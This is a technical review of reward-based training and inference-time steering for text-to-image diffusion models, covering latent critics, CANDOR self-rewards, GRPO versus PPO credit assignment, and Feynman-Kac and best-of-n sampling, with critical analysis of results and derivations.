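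Training on latents from the generator's own denoising removes part of the mismatch. *LatSearch* (2026) does this for video, but it adjusts each latent's target by its similarity to the final latent, so the score is still not an expected reward. Liang and colleagues fit their critic to the final rewards of trajectories sampled from the current policy, which matches the definition of value.

### Rewards from the model's own denoising

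A diffusion model can also supply a reward without human labels or a separate scorer. The reward comes from adding noise to an image the model has just made and measuring how accurately the model predicts that noise. SOLACE, an earlier method, rewards low error as a sign of quality.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) show in *CANDOR* that low error mostly means the picture is simple. They generated 16 images for each test prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Among images for the same GenEval prompt, the SOLACE score had a correlation of −0.75 with file size, a rough measure of visual complexity. When one image followed the prompt better than another, the score ranked them correctly 48% of the time, which is about chance. Measuring the error with a blank prompt gave almost identical rankings, so the score contained practically no information about the prompt.

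Training on this score with their own settings lowered GenEval from 0.69 to 0.47 and produced much simpler images, but the public SOLACE model scored about the same as the original.

CANDOR instead compares the error without the prompt to the error with it:

$$D=\log \mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log \mathrm{MSE}(y)$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the noise prediction, and both errors use the same noise. Suppose a plain blue background has an error of 0.100 without the prompt and 0.098 with it, while a crowded street scene that fits its prompt has errors of 0.50 and 0.45. SOLACE would score the background higher. CANDOR gives the background 0.02 and the street scene 0.11, because the prompt reduced the error more for the street scene. In training, CANDOR averages $D$ over eight noise samples at each of five timesteps, after putting the timesteps on a common scale. Flow-GRPO then gives each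 image one advantage, so CANDOR doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

This score identified the better of two images in 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text-rendering pairs, and it had almost no correlation with complexity. Training on this weak signal still raised the OCR score from 0.63 to 0.70 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. Stronger classifier-free guidance alone raised OCR only to 0.64. GenEval rose from 0.687 to 0.706, but tuning the original model's guidance already gave 0.690. For text rendering, CANDOR is still a much weaker reward than a text recognizer, since training directly on the OCR reward reaches 0.92.

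CANDOR can detect whether a picture matches the meaning the generator has learned for the prompt. A missing object or an unrelated scene should lower the score. But if the generator has learned a wrong meaning for a word, a picture that shows that meaning may score well. If a flaw makes the noise harder to predict by the same factor with and without the prompt, its effect cancels out, so the score may miss a distorted hand or an ugly colour. Fine detail is also hard to judge this way, since $D$ alone ranked images correctly only 51% to 52% of the time at the lowest noise level CANDOR used.

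A model could raise $D$ by getting worse at predicting noise without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by testing the trained model on a fixed set of images from the original model. Its error without the prompt had fallen slightly, so it had not raised $D$ this way in their run.

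## The diffusion model as its own critic

Liang and colleagues begin reward training with two copies of one pretrained diffusion model. One copy, the actor, continues to generate images, and the other becomes the critic. The critic's design closely resembles that of the latent reward models just described, but it learns from the actor's current images and keeps learning as the actor changes.

### Turning a denoiser into a value predictor

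A denoising network outputs an array the size of the latent, whereas a critic has to output one number. Both versions of the critic make this reduction with attention, in which a learned vector $q$ takes a weighted average over the image's tokens:

$$c=\sum_i w_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $k_i$ and $u_i$ are vectors that the layer computes from token $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of $k_i$. Training adjusts $q$, so the average can give more weight to the parts of the picture that affect the reward.

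For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a UNet, the noisy latent first passes through the standard denoising network. The critic cuts the resulting feature map into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds one learned summary token. A small attention layer gathers information from the patches into the summary token. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP, a stack of fully connected layers) then converts the summary token into the value $V_\phi(x_t,t,y)$, where $\phi$ are the critic's weights.

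Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a transformer and already works on tokens. Liang and colleagues attach a small branch at each of layers 7, 15 and 23, an idea they took from a method for one-step video generation. Each branch has its own learned query token, which gathers information from the image tokens at that layer and then passes through a feed-forward network. The critic concatenates the three resulting tokens, and an MLP maps them to the value. Using several depths probably helps because the last layers specialize in predicting velocity, and the features that matter for a reward may be clearer in earlier layers.

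The value head receives the timestep directly, although the backbone also takes it as an input. A small network converts the timestep into a scale, a shift and a gate for each channel. The scale and shift adjust the query token before attention, and the gate controls how much of the attention output goes into the result. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, giving the head the timestep raised the final score from 0.3496 to 0.3642. Giving it the prompt instead raised the score only to 0.3524, and giving it both raised the score to 0.3630. The prompt may add so little because the backbone's features already depend on it.

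A value head that receives the timestep can adjust how strongly it responds to the features at each noise level. This helps because true values lie closer together for noisier latents. For a fixed actor, the true value averaged over many trajectories is still the same at every timestep, because each value is the average of the values that can follow it.

### Training the actor and the critic together

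The new value head is untrained, so its first predictions are arbitrary, and updates based on them could damage the actor. Liang and colleagues therefore start with value pretraining, a short warm-up in which the actor generates images but only the critic learns. The critic minimizes the same squared error as DPOK's, with the image's actual reward as the target for every latent along the trajectory. In one iteration on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the critic learns from 192,000 latents (3,840 images of 50 steps each) but only 3,840 separate rewards.

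After the warm-up, each iteration goes as follows:

1. The actor generates one image per prompt, and the program stores every latent along the way and the probability of every step.
2. The decoder turns the finished latents into pictures, and the reward program scores them.
3. The critic predicts the reward from each stored latent. The advantage of a step is the actual reward minus the prediction for the latent before it, $\hat A_k=R-V_\phi(s_k)$.
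4. The program rescales the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the whole batch. It also limits advantages to between −10 and 10.
5. The program makes four gradient updates, each on a quarter of the images. The actor maximizes PPO's clipped objective, and the critic continues to minimize its squared error.

Liang and colleagues ran 300 such iterations. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used 384 images per iteration with CLIP and the preference rewards. They used 3,840 with GenEval and text rendering, because small batches made DDPO and GRPO unstable on those two rewards. The critic's learning rate was the same as the actor's for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ten times higher for 3.5 Medium. Training used eight H100 GPUs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and apparently 32 for 3.5 Medium.

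PPO requires random denoising steps, but the samplers that Liang and colleagues name, DDIM and discrete Euler, are deterministic in their usual form. Their appendix refers to a stochastic sampler but does not give its noise level, which anyone repeating the work would need. Flow-GRPO's results depended heavily on the noise level.

The recipe is close to one used for language models. *T1* (2026), on agents that carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, also uses a second full-size copy of the model with its output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, sets $\gamma=\lambda=1$, and trains the critic before the main run. The actor trains during that warm-up too, but only the critic is kept for the main run. *T1* also measured how much of the variation in rewards the critic's predictions explained, on a scale where a perfect critic scores 1 and one that always predicts the average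 scores 0. On one set of runs, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's raised the score from −39 to 0.11. A critic can therefore be far worse than a constant guess, and Liang and colleagues publish no comparable measure for theirs.

### The credit each step receives

Suppose an image takes four decisions to make and passes a pass-or-fail test, so the final reward is 1. The critic's predictions before the four decisions were 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the advantages before any rescaling across the batch. The last column assumes GRPO generated four images for the prompt and only this one passed.

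| Decision | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.73 |

(The 1.73 comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. As Lee and colleagues point out, Flow-GRPO's own code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would give 1.5 if half of all images passed. Either way, every step gets the same number.)

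Decision 2 made the image worse, since it lowered the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.4. Its advantage is negative with $\lambda=0$ but 0.5 with $\lambda=1$, the setting Liang and colleagues use. With $\lambda=1$, decision 1 also gets more credit than decision 3, which helped the most, and every step of a passing image has a positive advantage as long as the critic's predictions stay below 1. So on a single image, the critic doesn't isolate what each step contributed.

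The credit is right only on average. Suppose that, from the latent before decision 2, the actor is equally likely to take action A or action B, and that 40% of images pass after A and 60% after B. The next table gives each action's average advantage with the critic's value of 0.5 as the baseline, and with a baseline of 0.2, the average reward for the prompt, which GRPO estimates from its group.

| Action | Images that pass | Critic as baseline | Prompt average as baseline |
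| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 60% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the critic, A gets −0.1 on average, the same as with $\lambda=0$. With the prompt average, A's credit is positive, at 0.2, but B's is 0.4. The probabilities of A and B have to add up to 1, so adding 0.3 to both credits changes nothing. Subtracting it leaves −0.1 for A and 0.1 for B, as with the critic. Given enough images, GRPO and the critic therefore move the model in the same direction here.

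### Why one number per image can be enough

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove the general version for language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. Their proof starts by splitting the outcome into the changes in value along the way:

$$R-V(s_0)=\sum_k\big[V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]$$

The value after the last step is the reward itself, and all the intermediate values cancel. Now multiply both sides by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$, the direction that makes action $k$ more likely, and take the average. Changes in value before action $k$ depend only on the state it started from, so they drop out for the same reason that a baseline does. Changes after action $k$ average zero, because each value is already the expected value of what follows. Only the change caused by action $k$ is left:

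$$\mathbb E\big[(R-V(s_0))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\big]=\mathbb E\big[(V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\big]$$

The left side is the gradient that GRPO estimates, apart from the division by the standard deviation. The right side is the gradient for $\lambda=0$ with a perfect critic. A method that assigns the same advantage to every step therefore gives each step, on average, the same credit as a method that computes a separate advantage for each step.

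The proof assumes large groups and a next state that the action fully determines, and it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Most of this carries over to diffusion models. The action determines the next state if the action is the next latent, as in DDPO, and the expected reward can replace the chance of passing when rewards are graded. Small groups have little effect on the direction of the expected gradient. Its size shrinks by a fraction $1/G$, about 4% for a group of 24, because each image's own reward is part of the group average.

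Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives prompts different weights. A prompt on which half the images pass gets a weight of 2, and one on which 5% pass gets 4.6. The two methods then give the same direction for each prompt but combine the prompts differently. Flow-GRPO's code avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales all prompts equally.

Liang and colleagues describe GRPO's signal as coarse and claim that the critic assigns credit more finely. On this argument, the critic makes the training signal less noisy, mainly in the later steps. Before decision 4 in the four-step example, the image already has a 90% chance of passing. With the prompt average as the baseline, nearly every image that reaches this point pushes the model hard towards whatever noise the sampler drew last. With the critic as the baseline, the push is small unless the image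 fails, and the average squared advantage falls from 0.58 to 0.09.

This saving depends on the critic's estimate changing when the image's expected reward changes. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics for language models often distinguish good responses from bad ones but fail to track how the value changes within a single response, a problem it calls value flattening. A flattened critic would give nearly the same advantage at every step of an image, and so would improve little on a group average. Liang and colleagues show no predictions along a denoising trajectory, so it isn't known whether their critic has this problem. They also don't report any runs with $\lambda$ below 1, where changes in value from step to step would enter the advantage directly.

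These methods also don't assign credit separately to different parts of the picture. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to every position in the latent and every step. Liang and colleagues' critic outputs one value for the whole latent, so if the model draws the cups correctly but misspells the sign behind them, both parts of the picture get the same update.

### Results against DDPO and GRPO

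Liang and colleagues trained a separate model for each reward and compared the critic with DDPO and GRPO, using DanceGRPO's settings for both. All methods ran for 300 iterations and generated the same number of images per iteration. The table gives each trained model's score on the reward it was trained on, and "diverged" means that training failed.

| Model | Reward | Untrained | DDPO | GRPO | Latent critic |
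| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.2250 | 0.3233 | 0.3342 | 0.3431 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.1727 | 0.2752 | 0.3779 | 0.3912 |
| | PickScore | −1.0929 | 0.2187 | 0.2406 | 0.2458 |
| | GenEval | 0.1558 | 0.5455 | 0.5888 | 0.6392 |
| | OCR | 0.0660 | 0.2351 | 0.2518 | 0.2648 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP | 0.2275 | 0.2822 | 0.3006 | 0.3029 |
| | HPSv2.1 | 0.1750 | 0.2246 | 0.3604 | 0.3642 |
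| | PickScore | −1.4298 | 0.1976 | 0.2304 | 0.2320 |
| | GenEval | 0.2013 | diverged | 0.9620 | 0.9758 |
| | OCR | 0.0002 | diverged | 0.5653 | 0.5876 |

The critic outperformed GRPO in all ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. On metrics other than PickScore, it improved on the untrained model by 6% to 12% more than GRPO did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and by 2% to 4% more with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The clearest gain was on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, where about five more images in every hundred passed.

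The two PickScores for the untrained model look wrong, probably because they are on a different scale from the trained models' scores. Flow-GRPO's published PickScore for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is 23.31, so the trained models' scores here appear to be the usual values divided by 100. If the untrained model's score had also been divided by 100, its usual value would be −143.

Liang and colleagues write that the gains are especially clear on GenEval and text rendering, and suggest that predictions at each timestep are most useful when the reward is sparse. The absolute margins fit the first claim, but these two rewards also rose much more overall. As a share of the total improvement, the critic's margin stands out only for GenEval on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With that model, its relative lead on text rendering (7%) is about the same as on CLIP (8%) and HPSv2.1 (6%).

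If the two methods were equally good and the runs were independent, the critic would win ten out of ten about once in a thousand times. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but any single margin could still be noise. Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and they don't state how many images each score averages. If it were 2,000 images per model, the GenEval gap of 0.050 would have a standard error of about 0.015 from the choice of images alone, and a second training run could shift the gap further.

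The test also can't show whether the pictures got better, because it scores each model by the reward that model was trained to raise, and no people rated the images. Liang and colleagues' own examples from the GenEval model have simplified scenes and missing backgrounds.

The methods were compared on equal numbers of images, but not equal numbers of prompts. With DanceGRPO's groups of 12, a batch of 3,840 images covers 320 prompts for GRPO and 3,840 for the critic, so part of the critic's gain could come from seeing more prompts. DDPO had the same variety of prompts as the critic and did worse than GRPO, so variety alone isn't enough to beat GRPO. The critic also takes extra computation, and Liang and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal computing time.

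### How much depends on the critic's design

A second experiment used HPSv2.1 as the reward and replaced the latent critic with networks that take images as input. Its scores match those of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs above.

| Critic | Final HPSv2.1 | Time to compute values | Time to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent critic | 0.3912 | 10 s | 20 s |
| BLIP | 0.3612 | 35 s | 86 s |
| HPSv2.1 reward model | 0.3495 | 28 s | 52 s |
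| CLIP | 0.3323 | 33 s | 78 s |

The picture-based critics are slow partly because the decoder has to turn intermediate latents into pixels. All three also scored below GRPO, which reached 0.3779 without a critic. A poor critic can therefore be worse than a plain group average, and in these tests only the latent critic was good enough to be worth using.

Liang and colleagues argue that a critic should work on the same noisy latents as the actor, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input because the critics also differ in size and pretraining. The CLIP critic also keeps its encoders frozen and outputs only the similarity between prompt and picture. Training a latent critic with the same architecture from random weights would have shown how much the diffusion pretraining contributes.

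The CLIP result also casts doubt on DDPO as a baseline. A frozen similarity score can't learn to predict HPSv2.1 rewards, yet the run that used it reached 0.3323, compared with 0.2752 for DDPO. Some of the gap between DDPO and the critic-based runs must therefore come from other differences between the two training programs, which makes GRPO the more informative comparison.

The warm-up matters more than one might expect. Liang and colleagues varied its length on GenEval, again apparently with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

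| Warm-up iterations | Final GenEval |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5419 |
| 15 | 0.6392 |
| 50 | 0.6138 |
| 100 | 0.5932 |

Without a warm-up, the critic did worse than GRPO (0.5888) and slightly worse than DDPO (0.5455). Longer warm-ups also helped less, which Liang and colleagues don't explain. If the warm-up counts towards the 300 iterations, a 100-iteration warm-up would cut the actor's training by a third. Otherwise, the critic may overfit to the untrained actor's images, most of which fail the test.

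Timestep conditioning matters just as much. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removing it from the critic lowered the HPSv2.1 score to 0.3496, below GRPO's 0.3604. The lead over GRPO is therefore smaller than the effect of either design choice. The main results use the settings that scored best in these tests, while GRPO ran with settings taken from another paper. Similar tuning might have helped GRPO close some of the gap.

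### Training without guidance

The untrained scores in the main table are low because Liang and colleagues turn classifier-free guidance off. In Flow-GRPO's tests, the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, started at 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on text rendering, compared with 0.20 and 0.0002 in the table. Much of the improvement therefore restores abilities that the model already shows with guidance.

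This is clearest for text rendering. The critic-trained model scored 0.5876, about the same as the guided model before any reward training. Flow-GRPO then raised the guided model's score to 0.92. The prompts and scoring rules may differ between the two papers, so the comparison is only approximate. The critic-trained model has the advantage of running without guidance, which halves the number of passes through the network.

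The trained model scored 0.976 on GenEval, which compares well with published results. Nahim and colleagues list 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after 5,600 training steps and 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO, a variant that weights timesteps differently, after 3,800. Liang and colleagues made 1,200 updates, but they used large batches and 40 denoising steps per image, compared with 10 in Flow-GRPO's training. Flow-GRPO's reward was also easier to learn from because, as Zhang and Liu note, it gave partial credit, while Liang and colleagues used a pass-or-fail reward. Their GRPO baseline reached 0.962 with the same reward, so the critic contributed little to the high score.

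Liang and colleagues tested guidance during training too. Stronger guidance gave higher rewards at the start but slower and less steady improvement afterwards, and at a guidance scale of 10 the reward eventually fell. Training without guidance ended with the highest reward. This supports their choice to train without it, but doesn't show whether adding guidance after training would improve the images further.

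### When a critic is worth its cost

If a critic mainly reduces noise, it should be less useful with larger batches, since averaging over more images also reduces noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks and language models. It compared PPO and GRPO using the same training objective and number of trajectories per update, and varied how much PPO relied on its critic.

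They estimate how closely an update from $B$ trajectories points along the true gradient as

$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the best alignment that any number of trajectories can reach. Errors in the critic's intermediate predictions lower $c$ when $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda=1$ they don't, so a critic can only help or hurt through the noise. Suppose a critic halves $\nu$ from 2,000 to 1,000. With 96 images per update, the cosine rises from 0.21 to 0.30. With 9,600 it rises only from 0.91 to 0.95.

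The experiments broadly agree. On mathematics problems, PPO did better than GRPO at small batch sizes. GRPO matched PPO at 256 responses per update when PPO relied least on its critic, and overtook it at 1,024 when PPO relied most on its critic. GRPO needed larger batches for longer or more complex tasks. On a simulated running robot with 200 actions per episode, PPO with light or moderate reliance on its critic was still ahead at 65,536 trajectories. With five actions per episode, GRPO was ahead from 16 trajectories onwards. After accounting for the compute used by the critic in the language-model runs, Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are most worthwhile when the computing budget is small.

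Image generation takes 40 or 50 steps, each a choice of tens of thousands of numbers, which should favour a critic. Liang and colleagues use batches of 96 or 960 images per update, a range where having a critic could matter. Their runs with 96 images have some of the smallest margins over GRPO, such as 0.3642 against 0.3604 on HPSv2.1, although a critic is predicted to help more with smaller batches. Those runs also use different rewards from the larger ones, so isolating the effect of batch size would require training on one reward at several batch sizes.

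### A later latent critic with wider tests

As of November 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated Liang and colleagues' method, and their code does not seem to be public. The closest later work is *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its model, DeFlowCritic, is also built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and was trained on about 5,000 images from another generator, GPT-Image-1.5. Each image comes with its correct prompt and several prompts containing deliberate errors. For an image of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the prompt with a purple cat gets a target of 0.75, and the prompt with both colours wrong gets 0.5.

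DeFlowCritic is frozen during reward training, so it doesn't estimate the current actor's value. Its scores replace the final reward in Flow-GRPO. At each chosen timestep, the critic scores the latents of all the images in a group, and these scores are used to compute a separate advantage for that timestep. This doesn't isolate the contribution of a step either, because an image that scored higher than the others before the step still does after it.

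Khan and colleagues' critic is less reliable on very noisy latents, so they first denoise early latents deterministically to timestep 602 out of 1,000 and score the result. Starting from a diffusion model evidently didn't make the noisiest latents easy to judge, at least for a critic trained on so few images.

The tests also use metrics other than the training reward. GenEval2 and T2I-CompBench++ measure composition with prompts not used to train the critic or the actor, and HPSv3 measures image quality. "Fast" training leaves out guidance and the KL penalty.

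| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval2 composition | GenEval2 HPSv3 | T2I-CompBench++ composition | T2I-CompBench++ HPSv3 | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.10 | 6.66 | 52.37 | 7.76 | – |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 23.40 | 7.13 | 59.44 | 9.26 | 1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 22.70 | 4.45 | 58.64 | 5.71 | 0.1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO, DeFlowCritic | 21.44 | 8.07 | 59.37 | 10.34 | 0.1 |

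Fast training on the GenEval reward resembles Liang and colleagues' GenEval runs, which also don't use guidance. It improved composition on both new benchmarks but lowered image quality below that of the untrained model, which the GenEval score alone would not show. Training with DeFlowCritic improved composition by a similar amount and also raised image quality. However, the critic was trained on images chosen for their quality, so the gain in quality may come from what it rewards rather than from scoring unfinished latents.

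## Steering generation with the value estimate

Liang and colleagues reuse their critic after training to steer the actor during generation. At each denoising step, they compute the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the noisy latent and move the latent slightly in that direction. This is classifier guidance with a predicted reward in place of a class probability, and it does not change any weights.

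Other steering methods need no gradient. They generate extra candidates and drop the ones that look poor, either partway through or at the end.

### Reweighting the model's distribution

Pushing as hard as possible towards high rewards would lead to images that the original model would almost never make. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, set a more modest goal, which most steering methods share. They want to sample from the model's own distribution, reweighted by the reward:

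$$p^*(x_0\mid y)=\frac1Z\,p(x_0\mid y)\,\exp\!\big(R(x_0)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects them. At $\beta=0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an image's probability relative to another image's by about 2.7. The same distribution maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model, so steering and KL-regularized training have the same target distribution.

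To sample from it, a diffusion model needs the score function of its noised version. Let $q(x_t\mid x_0)$ be the probability that adding noise turns $x_0$ into $x_t$. Noising the reweighted images gives latents with density

$$p^*_t(x_t)=\frac1Z\int p(x_0)\,e^{R(x_0)/\beta}\,q(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0=\frac1Z\,p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb E\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid x_t\big]$$

where the second step is Bayes' rule. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes $Z$:

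$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x_t)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla\log\mathbb E\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid x_t\big]$$

The pretrained model supplies the first term, so steering only has to add the second. $\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{R/\beta}\mid x_t]$ is called the soft value function. It averages over the images that the unsteered model would generate from $x_t$, but the exponential gives most of the weight to those with the highest reward. This weighting accounts for the steering in the remaining denoising steps.

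Uehara and colleagues derive the same result one step at a time. The ideal distribution over the next latent is proportional to the model's usual Gaussian times $\exp(v/\beta)$, where $v$ is the next latent's soft value. If the soft value is approximately linear near the current latent, this distribution is also approximately Gaussian, with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2/\beta$ times the soft value's gradient, as in classifier guidance with a scale of $1/\beta$. The linear approximation is accurate only when the steps are small.

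### What the plain average leaves out

Liang and colleagues' critic predicts the plain expected reward $V(x_t)=\mathbb E[R\mid x_t]$, without the exponential. A series expansion shows how the two are related:

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid x_t\big]=\frac{V(x_t)}{\beta}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x_t)}{2\beta^2}+\dots$$

If $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of possible rewards, the first term dominates, and $\nabla V/\beta$ is a good approximation. For smaller $\beta$, it leaves out the advantage of latents whose outcome is uncertain but might be very good, such as a latent that leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, compared with one that always leads to 0.6.

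| | Latent A | Latent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain value | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Soft value, β = 10 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

A critic trained on plain averages scores A higher than B whatever $\beta$ is. According to the theory, B should score higher when $\beta$ is 1 or below, because later steering can usually reach the good outcome.

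Pass-or-fail rewards are a simpler case. If an image passes with probability $p$, the expectation is $1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, which depends only on $p$, so the plain critic's gradient has the right direction but the wrong length. At $\beta=0.1$, the theoretical gradient is about $100\,\nabla p$ when $p$ is 0.01 and about $1.1\,\nabla p$ when $p$ is 0.9, while the approximation gives $10\,\nabla p$ in both cases. The approximation therefore pushes too weakly when the image is very likely to fail and too strongly when it is likely to pass.

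One could avoid the approximation by training the critic to predict $e^{R/\beta}$. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) generally advise against this in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, because the targets become very large when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 0 gives a target of 1 and a reward of 1 gives a target of about 22,000.

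### The latent critic's two update rules

Write $g_t=\nabla_{x_t}V_\phi(x_t,t,y)$ for the critic's gradient and $\eta$ for the steering strength. For models that predict noise, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liang and colleagues change the prediction to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g_t$$

This follows from the theory. The score is the predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so adding $\eta\,g_t$ to the score subtracts $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta\,g_t$ from the noise prediction. A constant $\eta$ corresponds to a constant $\beta=1/\eta$.

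For flow-matching models they use

$$\hat v=v_\theta(x_t,t,y)+\eta\,g_t$$

and this rule does not follow. When the velocity $v$ is noise minus data, the score is $s=-\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)/t$, as in Flow-GRPO's sampler. Solving for the velocity gives

$$v=-\frac{x_t+t\,s}{1-t}$$

Adding $g_t$ to the score therefore changes the velocity by $-\frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$, and the rule should be

$$\hat v=v_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\eta\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$$

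The published rule has the opposite sign. Liang and colleagues define the velocity as noise minus data, so the sampler subtracts it at each step, and adding $\eta\,g_t$ to the velocity moves the latent towards lower predicted rewards. The signs would agree if the velocity were data minus noise and the sampler added it. Guidance raised rewards in their experiments, so the code probably uses a consistent sign and the paper mixes two conventions.

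Changing the convention can't make the strengths agree, because the factor $t/(1-t)$ varies with $t$. It is 9 at $t=0.9$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0.11 at $t=0.1$. Relative to the theory, a constant strength therefore gives a late step ($t=0.1$) 81 times as much weight as an early one ($t=0.9$).

Weaker steering may still be justified early in sampling, near pure noise. The factor $\frac{t}{1-t}$ grows without limit there, but the true value's gradient shrinks to compensate. By the covariance formula that Wang and Pang use, that gradient is $\frac{1-t}{t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0,R\mid x_t)$, so the exact steering term is $\mathrm{Cov}(x_0,R\mid x_t)/t$, which stays finite near pure noise. A learned critic's gradient also contains errors, which need not shrink near pure noise, so the correct factor would magnify them. A constant strength is harder to justify near the end of sampling, where the exact steering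 term fades to zero.

### Keeping the best of several images

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest alternative. The model generates $n$ images from independent noise, the reward program scores them, and the user keeps the best. If one image in ten passes a test, the best of four passes 34% of the time and the best of eight 57%. The method works with any reward and any sampler, but it finishes generating every image, even those that went wrong early.

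Sequential Monte Carlo tries to spend that computation better. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman-Kac steering. It has five steps:

1. The sampler starts $k$ images, called particles, from independent noise and denoises them in parallel.
2. At a few checkpoints, the program decodes the model's current guess at each finished image and scores it with the ordinary reward model.
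3. Each particle receives a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated reward.
4. The program draws $k$ particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising particles are usually copied and weak ones disappear.
5. Denoising continues with fresh noise, so the copies drift apart. At the end, the user can keep the particle with the highest reward.

The weights can be very uneven. If four particles have estimated rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, each draw has a 72% chance of picking the first particle and a 27% chance of picking the second. On average, about three of the four new particles are copies of the first.

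Singhal and colleagues require the weights along a trajectory to multiply to $e^{R/\beta}$. One way to do this is to weight each particle by its gain in estimated value since the previous checkpoint. With enough particles, the samples then follow the reweighted distribution even if the intermediate estimates are poor, though poor estimates raise the number of particles needed.

*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow matching and allows both deterministic and random steps. With purely deterministic steps, two copies would remain identical to the end, because only added noise makes them differ. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), which works on protein structures, therefore resamples only at steps where the sampler adds noise.

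Singhal and colleagues tested the method with four particles, 100 denoising steps and ImageReward as the reward. The table gives the best particle's scores and those of models trained on human preferences with DPO.

| Model | Method | GenEval | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | 0.448 | 0.187 |
| | One image, DPO-trained model | 0.467 | 0.343 |
| | Best of four | 0.524 | 0.737 |
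| | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.546 | 0.898 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.557 | 0.871 |
| | One image, DPO-trained model | 0.581 | 0.859 |
| | Best of four | 0.635 | 1.236 |
| | Feynman-Kac steering | 0.649 | 1.298 |

GenEval scores also rose, although steering didn't use GenEval, so the improvement wasn't limited to the reward model's own score. But plain best-of-four achieved about four-fifths of the gain in ImageReward. Steering and best-of-four both beat the DPO-trained models on these measures, but they need extra computation for every image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering took 8.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for one ordinary image. Steering also improved models that had already been trained, raising the DPO-trained SDXL from 0.581 to 0.676 on GenEval.

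### Choosing at every step

Soft value-based decoding, the method of Li and colleagues, draws $M$ candidates for the next latent at each step of generating a single image and scores them with a value estimate. The sampler then continues from one candidate, either drawn with exponential weights or chosen for having the highest score. Li and colleagues choose the highest-scoring candidate by default and use 20 candidates per step for images. DRM's step-wise sampling works the same way, using a latent reward model to score the candidates.

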